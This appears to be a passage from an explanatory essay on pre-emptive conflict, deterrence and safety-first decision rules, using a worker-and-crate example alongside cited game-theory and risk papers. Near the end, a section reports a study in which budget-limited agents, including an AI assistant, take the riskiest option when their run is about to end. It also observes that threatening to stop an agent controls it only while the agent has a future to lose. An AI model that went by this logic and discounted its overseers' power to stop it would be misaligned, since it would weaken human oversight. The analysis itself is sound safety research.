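Refraining is safe only if the rival refrains too. Suppose a crew estimates from its records that there is a 5% chance the other will attack. That is below the limit of 1/8, so the crew should refrain. If it distrusts its records and assumes 20% to be on the safe side, it will attack. If the other crew reasons the same way, they will fight even though each had evidence that the other was 95% likely to leave it alone.

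The worst-case rule is even more aggressive. The lowest payoff from attacking is W, which is higher than S, the lowest payoff from refraining. The rule therefore always recommends attack, no matter how valuable peace is or how unlikely the rival is to strike.

A rule against striking first has the opposite effect. A crew that obeys it refrains at any p, and gets 0 if the rival attacks. In the yard, a ban on lifting, a guarded belief and the worst-case rule all led the worker to carry. Here, the ban stops the crew from starting a fight, while a guarded belief or the worst-case rule can lead it to start one. Anyone who tells an agent to be conservative therefore has to say whether it should avoid starting a conflict or avoid being attacked first.

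### Why more weapons can weaken peace

The usual argument for deterrence is that weapons make attack less tempting by making war worse. Chassang and Padro i Miquel show that this argument holds if both sides know exactly what peace is worth and each knows that the other knows it. Peace is then possible whenever V is at least F, and more weapons on both sides lower F.

They then suppose that the payoff from each period of peace varies a little and that each side observes it with a small private error. As in the global games of the previous section, neither side can be sure how the other sees the situation, so the pre-emptive incentive starts to matter. As the errors and the variation shrink toward zero, lasting peace remains possible only if it is risk-dominant. For equally armed rivals, this means V must be greater than F + W − S. Even then, peace isn't guaranteed, because attacking is still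 the best reply to a rival who always attacks.

More weapons lower F, W and S. Lower F and W make peace easier to keep, but lower S makes it harder, so weapons threaten peace if they hurt the victim of a surprise attack much more than they hurt anybody else. The table gives invented payoffs for the crews at three levels of armament, with lasting peace worth 9 throughout.

| Weapons | F | W | S | Peace must be worth at least F | With private doubts, it must be worth more than F + W − S |
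| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bare hands | 8.2 | 7.2 | 6.5 | 8.2 | 8.9 |
| Clubs | 8 | 7 | 0 | 8 | 15 |
| Explosives | −99 | −99.5 | −100 | −99 | −98.5 |

Without private doubts, peace is possible in every row, and each step up in weapons makes it more secure. With them, peace is possible with bare hands or explosives but not with clubs. Explosives restore it because they wreck the yard whoever uses them first, so there is little to gain from getting in before the rival. (The worst-case rule would still recommend attacking, to get −99.5 instead of −100.)

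Chassang and Padro i Miquel suggest that this could explain why nuclear weapons seem to have helped keep the peace in the Cold War while semi-automatic rifles seem to have fuelled civil wars in Africa. The explanation is plausible, but these cases are a weak test of the theory because the model can produce many patterns, depending on how destruction rises with the stock of weapons. The result for very destructive weapons also depends on the assumption that the pre-emptive incentive is smallest when stocks are largest. That assumption would fail if one side found a way to destroy the other's weapons before the other side could use them.

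Unequal strength can also help keep the peace. Suppose one crew is much stronger, with F at 8.5, W at 8 and S at 6, while the weaker crew's figures are 1, 0.1 and 0. Peace is worth 9 to both. The product of the losses from abandoning peace is 0.5 × 8 = 4, and the product of the pre-emptive incentives is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, so peace is risk-dominant. The weaker crew will lose a fight whether or not it strikes first, so it has little reason to attack out of fear, and the stronger crew can see this. But the weaker crew must still be able to do enough damage to keep the stronger crew's payoff from striking first from exceeding 9, because otherwise the stronger crew would attack out of greed.

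Outside intervention has a similar double effect. Suppose that on some later day of a war, a side that struck first would get 0.5, each side would get 0.3 if both had started the war, and the victim of a surprise attack would get −0.6. A peacekeeping force could stop the war before then and impose a settlement worth 0.8 a day to each side. If only the predatory incentive matters, the promise of a settlement weakens peace because it raises the attacker's expected payoff on that day from 0.5 to 0.8. With private doubts, the relevant figure is the attacker's payoff plus the payoff when both start the war, minus the victim's payoff. The settlement lowers this figure from 1.4 to 0.8, which makes peace easier to keep. If the victim would have recovered enough by then to get 0.2, the figure without the settlement is only 0.6, and the promise does harm. Late intervention is therefore most useful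 when the victim of a first strike keeps falling further behind.

### When talk can help

Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, study fear of a rival's motives. Two leaders each decide whether to arm. If neither does, both get a payoff of 0. Arming lowers a leader's payoff by c, and each leader knows only his own c. A leader who arms alone also gains μ, and one who stays unarmed while the other arms loses d. A leader whose c is below μ will arm whatever the other does.

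Suppose d is 10, μ is 0.1, and c is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 8. Then 1.25% of leaders would arm regardless of what they expect their rival to do. A 1.25% chance of facing such a leader leads those with costs up to about 0.22 to arm as well, raising the share to 2.8%. The higher chance of facing an armed rival then leads more leaders to arm, raising the share to 4.7%. By the fifteenth step every leader arms, although almost all of them would have preferred that nobody did.

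This spread reaches everyone if, for every cost c, d times the share of leaders with costs up to c is at least c. It can stop early if low costs are rare. For example, if the share with costs up to c is (c/8)², there is an equilibrium in which only about one leader in 6,000 arms.

Talking beforehand can prevent the full spread, even though every leader wants the other to stay unarmed and so has a reason to sound peaceful. (Aumann raised the same difficulty about promises to lift.) In Baliga and Sjöström's solution, each leader announces "dove" or "hawk". Leaders with fairly low costs, but not the lowest, say "hawk", and everyone else says "dove". Two hawks both stay unarmed, while a hawk and a dove both arm. This suits the hawks, who care most about matching the other leader, because the announcements tell them what the other will do. When two doves meet, those with the lowest costs arm anyway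 and the rest do not. The peaceful majority can accept this risk because the leaders who said "hawk" are no longer among the doves, so fewer doves might arm.

With the numbers above, Baliga and Sjöström's equations imply that neither side arms in about 62% of encounters, one side arms alone in 23%, and both arm in 15%. Without talk, both always arm. If μ falls from 0.1 to 0.001, neither side arms in about 95% of encounters. So talk works well only if very few leaders would arm regardless, and even then some doves are lying. They cite the 1935 naval accord, in which Hitler agreed to limit the German fleet to 35% of the British one without intending to keep to it.

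The result has limits. If striking first brings a large advantage, a leader may want to attack even a rival he trusts, and talk won't remove that temptation. Talk also can't solve a problem caused by faulty warning systems.

### Protection, delay and verifiable restraint

Protection makes a surprise attack less damaging. If each crew kept a spare hoist in a locked shed, so that the victim of a seizure still got 6.5, the pre-emptive incentive would fall from 7 to 0.5. A crew gives up 1 by attacking a peaceful rival, which is more than 0.5, so peace would become risk-dominant. If the spare also made seizure less profitable, F would fall and peace would be even safer.

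A side can gain by giving up its own ability to surprise. Suppose h is 0.5 and the rival has a 60% chance of attacking by mistake. Attacking is then worth 0.2 to the side and refraining 0.1, so it attacks. The rival foresees this, and both end up with 0. If the side could never achieve surprise, attacking would be worth nothing, so it would refrain. The rival would know that, and both would do better. Schelling compares such rivals to distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault, where one partner should buy the other's padlock if the other can't afford it.

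Protection also gives a side time to check an alarm before responding. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling argues for forces that can survive an attack, and so don't have to be launched at the first alarm. In the lookout example, a side that believed there was a 17% chance of attack after one alarm could wait for a second, independent report. A second alarm would raise the chance to about 95%, and the lack of one would lower it to about 0.2%. By waiting, the side would attack by mistake on about one quiet day in 10,000 instead of one in 100. But waiting makes sense only if the side could survive an attack in the meantime.

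Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) recall a real case in *Arms Races and Conflict*. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw five American missiles on his early warning system, decided it was a false alarm and didn't report it. He later said he had been guessing.

Rivals might also agree to react less readily to alarms. Schelling notes that such a promise is hard to check, because it concerns how someone will interpret evidence in a future emergency, and the first sign of a breach may be war. Physical arrangements are easier to verify. For instance, the crews could leave the hoist's key with the site manager overnight, which would make an attack before morning impossible.

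The right remedy depends on what the rivals are unsure about. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2025) distinguishes doubt about a rival's aims or strength, mistakes about what the rival has done, and doubt about how the rival has interpreted earlier events. If a worker on one crew moves the hoist without orders, the rival crew may mistake it for an attack. A phone call that morning might prevent that mistake, but talks about long-term aims won't.

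### Experiments on pre-emptive attack

In several experiments, people could attack each other but had no money to gain by it. In *Preemptive strike*, Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013) found that the possibility of being attacked was alone enough to lead a significant proportion of participants to attack first. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) used the same game with 176 participants and concluded that they attacked out of fear, not spite. Participants attacked members of their own group about as often as they attacked outsiders.

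In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, Abbink and de Haan (2014) let pairs of players build up earnings over many rounds. Either player could wipe out the other's earnings at any time, which also stopped the victim from striking back. Fear led up to 80% of participants to strike.

Abbink, Dong and Huang added an arms race, with 228 participants playing in pairs for 13 rounds. Players earned between 1.70 and 3.40 Australian dollars a round from lotteries and could buy one "rocket" a round for a dollar. A strike cost 1.50 dollars and destroyed the side with fewer rockets, or both sides if they were tied. A destroyed player lost all earlier lottery earnings and 90% of later ones. Players who cared only about money, and expected the same of others, would never buy a rocket or strike.

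| Version | Pairs with a strike | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each player sees the other's rockets | 13 of 29 | 45% |
| Rockets hidden | 3 of 29 | 10% |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead | 21 of 30 | 70% |
| The same head start, with chances to trade | 7 of 26 | 27% |

In the first version, three of the 13 strikes came in the last round, when a player who was ahead had nothing left to fear, so fear doesn't explain every strike. But nine came as soon as one player was one rocket ahead, as we would expect from someone afraid of losing the lead.

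Hiding the rockets made strikes rarer, although players spent about as much on them (7.60 dollars on average, against 7.22). In Chassang and Padro i Miquel's model, private doubts about what peace is worth make it harder to keep. Here the players were instead unsure who would win, and a player who can't tell whether a strike will backfire has a good reason to hold off.

A head start of half a rocket is small enough for the weaker player to overturn in one round, so its effect need not contradict the claim that inequality can help. Of the 21 strikes in that version, 15 came when the players were half a rocket apart, while seven of the nine peaceful pairs kept a gap of at least one and a half rockets. This fits the theory, in which a large gap removes the fear that a small one creates. But the support is weak because the players chose the gaps themselves, and those who built a safe lead may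 have been more peaceful to begin with.

In *Preventive Wars* (2022), the same team of Abbink, Dong and Huang later studied a declining power that can fight now or face a stronger rival later. They found fewer wars when the shift in power was smaller, when the rising side could commit itself in advance, and when the two sides could communicate or met repeatedly.

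## Safety-first rules and aversion to risk

A crew may correctly believe that its rival will probably leave it alone, yet strike first because it is unwilling to accept a small chance of losing the hoist. This caution comes from how the crew ranks gambles and requires no change in its beliefs. To compare ways of ranking gambles, it is best to read the crate payoffs as money, because utilities already reflect how the worker feels about gambling.

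### Rules with a floor

Suppose the worker needs to earn 5 today to pay her rent. In 1952 the economist A. D. Roy proposed choosing the action least likely to yield less than a minimum like this one. Carry always pays at least 7, whereas Lift pays 0 with probability 1 − r, so Roy's rule selects Carry even if r is 0.999. The two tie only at r = 1, where Lift has the higher average pay.

An agent may know the mean and spread of a payoff without knowing its full distribution. For such cases, as *Risks and Rewards Minimizing Shortfall Probability* explains, Roy turned to Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity can be far from its mean. If a payoff X has mean m and standard deviation σ, and the floor d is below m, then any payoff at or below d is at least m − d away from the mean. Therefore

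P(X ≤ d) ≤ P(|X − m| ≥ m − d) ≤ σ²/(m − d)².

This upper limit is lowest for the action with the highest (m − d)/σ, so the agent picks that action. At r = 0.95, the ratio is 1.8 for Lift and 13.5 for Carry.

The ratio is only a rough substitute for the probability. At r = 0.95 it guarantees only that Lift will miss the floor at most 31% of the time, when the true figure is 5%. It also treats unusually high payoffs as risk. An action that pays 6 or 106 with equal chances never misses a floor of 5, but its ratio is only 1.02. An action that pays 8 nine times in ten and 4 otherwise has a ratio of 2.17, so the agent would choose it and miss the floor one time in ten. If payoffs follow a normal distribution, the ratio and the true probability rank actions the same way.

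Telser's *Safety First and Hedging* (1955) proposed a less extreme rule than Roy's. The agent sets a limit on the probability of falling below the floor, and picks the action with the highest mean among those that meet it. With a limit of 5%, Lift qualifies once r reaches 0.95, and the worker lifts because Lift then has the higher mean. An expected-value maximiser would lift from r = 0.875. If the partner always means to lift, a worker following Telser's rule lifts only if the foreman stops the partner at most one time in twenty, compared with one time in eight for an expected-value maximiser.

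Kataoka kept the limit on the probability of missing the floor but let the floor vary. His rule picks the action with the highest floor that the agent can meet with a set confidence, here 95%. If r is below 0.95, the worker can count on 7 from carrying and 0 from lifting. From 0.95 upward, she can count on 8 from carrying and 9 from lifting, so she again switches to lifting at 0.95. If her rent fell to 0, no action could miss the floor in Telser's rule, so she would lift under that rule once r reached 0.875, but Kataoka's threshold would stay at 0.95.

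### The size of the shortfall

Roy's rule depends only on how often a payoff falls below the floor, so it would rank a 1% chance of losing 1,000 above a 2% chance of earning 4.99, as long as both actions otherwise paid at least 5. Kataoka's rule can also select an action with a small chance of a severe loss. Suppose r is 0.95 and a lone lift injures the worker so badly that her payoff is −1,000. Lifting still yields at least 9 with probability 0.95, so the rule selects Lift, although the average payoff from lifting is now −41.45. Telser's rule would select Carry because the injury lowers the average payoff from lifting, even though the limit doesn't account for the injury's size.

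*Conditional value at risk*, also known as expected shortfall, accounts for how bad the worst cases are by averaging their payoffs, for example over the worst 5%. At r = 0.95, the worst 5% of lifts are all lone lifts, so Lift scores 0 and Carry scores 7. At r = 0.99, lone lifts make up a fifth of the worst 5%, so Lift scores 0.8 × 9 = 7.2 and Carry scores 0.2 × 7 + 0.8 × 8 = 7.8. Lift scores higher only when lone lifts make up less than an eighth of the worst 5%, which requires r above 0.99375. Averaging over all cases gives ordinary expected value, and averaging over an ever smaller share of the worst cases approaches the worst-case rule.

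Expected shortfall averages the outcomes in the worst cases, so it can still hide differences among them. If one job pays 0 in all of its worst 5% of cases, and another pays 4 in half of its worst 5% and −4 in the other half, both have an expected shortfall of 0. Sarma and colleagues warn in *Comparing Downside Risk Measures for Heavy Tailed Distributions* that expected shortfall may fail to distinguish assets with different levels of risk.

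There is also a case for ignoring the size of a shortfall. Jansen, Koedijk and de Vries (2000), in *Portfolio Selection with Limited Downside Risk*, suggest that it may be better to treat all returns below the survival threshold as equally risky. A worker whose landlord will evict her whether she pays 4 or nothing has little reason to care which she pays. This defence fails when someone else bears the rest of the loss.

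### Axioms that a fixed limit breaks

A fixed limit on the chance of ruin conflicts with two axioms of expected-utility theory, continuity and independence, as Arzac (1974) points out in *Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection*. Continuity requires that if one action is better than another, a small enough added chance of something bad won't reverse the ranking. When r is exactly 0.95, Lift just meets the 5% limit and ranks first. Raising the chance of a lone lift by one in a million puts it over the limit, and no increase in the pay for a joint lift can make up for that.

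To see the conflict with independence, suppose r is 0.94. Lift has a 6% chance of missing the floor, so a worker who follows Telser's rule carries. Now suppose the manager will toss a coin tomorrow morning and, if it lands heads, close the yard and pay everyone 7. If the worker plans tonight, Lift has only a 3% chance of missing the floor, so it passes the test. It also averages 7.73 against 7.47 for Carry, so she plans to lift. If the coin then lands tails, the risk is 6% again and she switches to Carry, even though she has learned nothing about her partner or the crate from the toss.

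Arzac's remedy is to replace the limit with a fixed penalty K for falling below the floor, so that an action is worth its mean minus K times the probability of missing the floor. He relies on a theorem of Harry Markowitz, that this is the only way to rank gambles by their mean and chance of ruin alone without breaking the axioms. In the yard, Lift is then best when

r ≥ (7 + K)/(8 + K),

and a penalty of 12 gives the same threshold as the 5% limit. But if a joint lift paid 16, the penalty would let the worker lift from about r = 0.70, whereas the limit would still hold her to 0.95.

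The limit can also lead to a poor choice among investments. In one of Arzac's examples, three portfolios have ruin probabilities of 35%, 55% and 75% and average final wealth of 0.89, 0.97 and 1.12. An investor with a 60% limit picks the second. Tossing a coin between the other two would also give a 55% chance of ruin, but a higher average of about 1.005.

### Curved utility and weighted probabilities

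The standard account of risk aversion keeps the axioms. It averages as usual but uses a concave utility function, one that rises more slowly as money increases. In the talk *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma uses the square root of money as an example. A certain £100 has a utility of 10, while a 50% chance of £300 has an expected utility of 8.66, although its expected payout is £150. With the same function, the worker in the yard lifts once r reaches 0.939.

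This explains caution by the fact that each extra pound matters less than the one before. That seems the wrong explanation when each extra unit of the good at stake is worth as much as the last. Thoma, in a chapter with the same title, imagines a rescue centre with one team and two accidents. At one accident the team will certainly save one person, and at the other it has a 50% chance of saving three and will otherwise save nobody. Every life counts equally, so a centre that maximises expected value sends the team to the second accident. Thoma thinks that many people would choose the first and that doing so is neither irrational nor immoral. She calls this *pure* risk aversion, because it remains after we have settled how valuable each result is.

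The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory that allows it. In her *risk-weighted* theory, an action with two possible payoffs is worth

low + w(p) × (high − low),

where low and high are the utilities of the two payoffs and p is the probability of the high one. A risk-averse agent has a w(p) below p, so the possible improvement on the worst result counts for less. With more payoffs, the agent starts from the worst and adds each improvement, weighted by w of the chance of doing at least that well.

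If w(p) = p², the second accident is worth 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 lives, which is less than the certain 1. If the crate payoffs measure value directly, the worker lifts when r² is at least 7/8, so r must be at least about 0.935.

The risk-weighted worker gives less weight to good results, whether or not her partner lifts, while a worker with a guarded belief replaces r with a lower number. The two can therefore choose differently between carrying and sweeping, which pays 7.7 if the partner lifts and 8.7 if she doesn't. Suppose r is 0.9. A worker who guardedly believes it to be 0.81 values sweeping at 7.89 and carrying at 7.81, so she sweeps. The risk-weighted worker also values carrying at 7.81, but she values sweeping at only 7.7 + 0.1² = 7.71, so she carries.

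Buchak's theory violates the independence axiom. At r = 0.92, the risk-weighted worker prefers Carry to Lift by 7.85 to 7.62. If a coin toss gives her an even chance of receiving 9 whichever she chooses, she prefers Lift by 8.29 to 8.17. An agent with a concave utility function would ignore the toss because it affects both actions equally. In the theory's defence, the toss halves the overall chance of ending up with nothing, from 8% to 4%, and an agent may reasonably care about a gamble as a whole. The drawback is the same kind of change of mind that Telser's rule produced, since the worker prefers Carry again once she learns that she has lost the toss.

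The table gives the value of r from which each rule selects Lift, first with the usual payoffs and then with one payoff changed.

| Rule | Usual payoffs | A joint lift pays 16 | A lone lift pays 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected value | 0.875 | 0.467 | 0.750 |
| Risk-weighted, w(p) = p² | 0.935 | 0.683 | 0.866 |
| Square-root utility | 0.939 | 0.693 | 0.790 |
| Penalty of 12 below a floor of 5 | 0.950 | 0.704 | 0.938 |
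| Telser or Kataoka, 5% limit | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| Conditional value at risk, worst 5% | 0.994 | 0.973 | 0.988 |
| Roy, floor of 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the usual payoffs, we could hardly tell the second and third rules apart by watching the worker. They differ most when lifting alone becomes less painful.

### Actions that gain from risk aversion

We can predict how more risk aversion will shift an agent's choices without knowing its exact utility function. *Playing it Safe* defines action A as safer than action B if making the agent more risk averse never shrinks the set of beliefs at which it prefers A to B. When there are only two states and neither action dominates the other, A is safer exactly when both its payoffs lie between B's two payoffs. For example, Carry yields 7 or 8 and Lift yields 0 or 9, so Carry is safer.

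This is because a concave function is flatter at the top. Lifting could move the worker from 8 to 9, at the top of the scale, or from 7 down to 0. Extra curvature shrinks the gain relative to the loss, whatever the original function.

The rival crews at the hoist had the same payoffs, with attack in place of Carry. Attack is therefore the safer action in this sense, and risk aversion makes a crew more willing to attack first. With square-root utility, a crew refrains only if it thinks the chance of being attacked is below about 6%, instead of 12.5%.

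Risk aversion can also encourage people to accept a loss that benefits others. In a whistleblowing example from the same paper, everyone gains if at least one person reports, but each reporter gives up part of that gain. Suppose everyone gets 9 if somebody reports and 5 if nobody does, minus 1 for anyone who reports. A reporter gets 8 for certain, while someone who stays silent gets 9 or 5. Reporting is safer, so more risk-averse people are more willing to report. Interference can remove this effect. If the foreman might punish a reporter, leaving her with 3, neither action is safer than the other.

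Being more cautious about a probability can lead an agent to choose a riskier option. Suppose one job pays a worker 6 if the partner stays away and 5 if the partner comes, while another pays 3 if the partner stays away and 9 if the partner comes. The first job is safer, and if the probability r that the partner comes is 0.4, it also has the higher expected value, 5.6 against 5.4. Now suppose the worker thinks r could be anything from 0.4 to 1 and judges each job by its lowest expected value. The first job drops to 5 and the second stays at 5.4, so the worker chooses the second, riskier job.

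### When survival calls for a gamble

A wish to survive can make an agent cautious even if it only maximises expected value. Suppose the foreman will dismiss the worker after her next lone lift, and she has 20 more days of work ahead, worth about 8 each. A lone lift then costs her 160 in future pay, which acts like a penalty of K = 160, so she lifts only if r is above 0.994. The penalty shrinks as the remaining days run out, and on the last day the threshold is back to 0.875.

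The same wish can make an agent reckless. If the worker's rent is 9 instead of 5, carrying can never earn enough to pay it. Roy's rule then selects Lift whenever r is above zero, even at r = 0.1, where lifting averages 0.9 and carrying averages 7.1. Arzac's penalty also makes people below the survival level welcome fair gambles that could raise them above it. Arzac thinks this is realistic and cites research on Pakistani farmers and American oil prospectors.

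Both effects appear in a model of agents that have to stop when their resources run out. In Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, an agent has a budget that rises and falls with its rewards. If a loss would take the budget below zero, the agent loses only what it has left, and the run ends. The value of having budget b at time t is

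v_t(b) = E[max(−b, R)] + Σ P(b′) v_{t+1}(b′),

where R is the next reward and the sum covers only positive budgets b′. The first term favours risk, because the agent doesn't feel losses larger than its budget. The second favours safety, because an agent whose run has ended collects nothing more.

Their example is an AI assistant whose user will end the conversation if satisfaction runs out. The assistant can ask for more detail, which earns 1 for certain. A moderate answer earns 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 20 otherwise, and a deeply detailed answer earns 10 with probability 0.95 and loses 100 otherwise. The averages are 1, 7 and 4.5, so the moderate answer is best. But if satisfaction stands at 10 and only one round remains, both possible losses count as only 10, and the averages become 1, 8 and 9. The assistant then picks the detailed answer, which risks the largest loss.

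Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that an agent with a large enough budget maximises expected reward. With a small budget, it tends to protect its survival when many rounds remain and to take risks when few remain.

In a second example, the agent chooses each round between a certain gain of 1 and a fair coin toss for plus or minus 10. The toss averages zero, so an agent that bore its losses in full would never take it. For an agent with a budget of 1 and three rounds to play, working backward gives an expected total gain of 5.875 if it starts with the toss and 5.5 if it starts with the certain gain, so it tosses. With ten rounds to play, the toss gives 9 and the certain gain gives 10, so it takes the certain gain.

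Jarne Ornia and colleagues gave this example to five language models. All five chose the certain gain in the ten-round game. In the three-round game, the two models without extended reasoning also chose the certain gain. The three reasoning models did the same when told to think little, but chose the toss when told to think as long as they needed. The team presents these results as an illustration, not as statistical evidence, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

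Whoever the agent works for may bear losses that don't affect the agent. Increasing the penalty for a bad result won't help, because an assistant with a budget of 10 treats a loss of 1,000 like a loss of 100. The remedy is to reward an alternative that shares no possible results with the dangerous action. Here, that means adding more than 8 to the reward for the neutral result of asking for detail. If every alternative shares a possible result with the dangerous action, the proof doesn't guarantee a remedy.

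In the model, the agent knows all the probabilities and has a single resource, and there is no opponent. The model still suggests that threatening to stop an agent can control it only while the agent has a future to lose. For example, a foreman cannot influence a worker by threatening to dismiss her if she knows he will dismiss her tonight whatever she does.

### Many choices taken together

Thoma argues that designers have a reason to make a program risk neutral because it may make the same kind of choice thousands of times. If a designer has to settle 100 independent versions of the rescue case at once, always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people, while always choosing the other accident saves 150 on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100.

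Thoma gives a similar example with cars. If a car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing one person at the roadside, and if it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car. Over 100,000 independent cases, staying in lane kills 300 people on average. Changing lanes kills 200 on average, with about a 0.7% chance of more than 250 deaths. A single driver might stay in lane to rule out killing two people, but she thinks this would be unreasonable as a policy for every car.

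On her view, a risk-averse driver and a risk-neutral designer can both be reasonable because they face different choices. It is hard to decide whose agent the car is. If it acts for the driver, more people will almost certainly die overall. If it acts for the designer or regulator, it will sometimes do what a thoughtful driver would have refused to do, and it may be unfair to hold the driver responsible.

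*Risk and Uncertainty* (Samuelson 1963), the classic discussion of such cases, describes a colleague who would refuse a single favourable bet but accept a long series of them. Samuelson thought this pattern hard to reconcile with expected utility. He also considered the rule of always choosing whatever will more probably leave you better off, and found its attraction superficial. Under this rule, the worker in the yard would lift whenever r was above one half, although at r = 0.51 lifting averages 4.6 and carrying 7.5. The rule can also rank options in a cycle. If three equally likely states pay 1, 2 and 3 under action A, 2, 3 and 1 under B, and 3, 1 and 2 under C, then B probably beats A, C probably beats B, and A probably beats C. Being almost certain to do better is therefore not enough by itself to justify a choice, but in Thoma's examples the option that is almost certain to do better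 also has the higher average.

Her argument also needs the cases to be independent, as she says explicitly, and interference often makes them fail together. Suppose a manager has to decide how workers should handle 1,000 crates, and r is 0.9. Lifting averages 8,100 in total and carrying 7,900. If each partner's failure is independent, lifting has only about a 0.5% chance of earning less than carrying. But the failures might all come from the foreman, who is in the yard on a tenth of days and stops every partner when he is there. If the crates are spread over 50 days, the chance that lifting earns less is then about 23%. If he instead decides once, with probability 0.1, to stop every lift for the whole job, the chance is 10% however many crates there are, and when he does stop them, lifting earns nothing while carrying earns 7,000.

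Even a weak link between the cases matters. On each crate, lifting beats carrying by 0.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 2.4. If ρ is the correlation between any two crates, the average advantage over n crates has a standard deviation of

2.4 × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

With 1,000 independent crates, the standard deviation of the average gain per crate is about 0.08, well below the advantage of 0.2. With a correlation of 1% between crates, it can't fall below 0.24, no matter how many crates the manager adds. Correlation therefore removes the near-certainty that made caution look unreasonable. It doesn't change the average gain from carrying, so somebody who is risk neutral for other reasons should still carry the crates.

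A shared policy can link the cases, because others may learn it. Human drivers learned to keep going when they met automated cars that always yielded, and a foreman who hears that every crew has orders to lift may spend more time in the yard. If he does, the value of r for one crate no longer holds for a thousand.

Repetition can favour the safe action when a loss ends the series. Suppose r is 0.95, and a lone lift pays 0 and injures the worker so badly that she never works again. On any single day, lifting still averages more than carrying. But if she lifts every day for 100 days, she has only a 0.6% chance of getting through them all, and her total averages about 170. Carrying every day averages 795. Repetition has the opposite effect in the rescue case, where a failed rescue doesn't stop the team from going out again. Risk neutrality still gives the right answer if the worker applies it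 to the total instead of to each day's pay. The plan with the highest average total is to carry for 98 days and lift on the last two.
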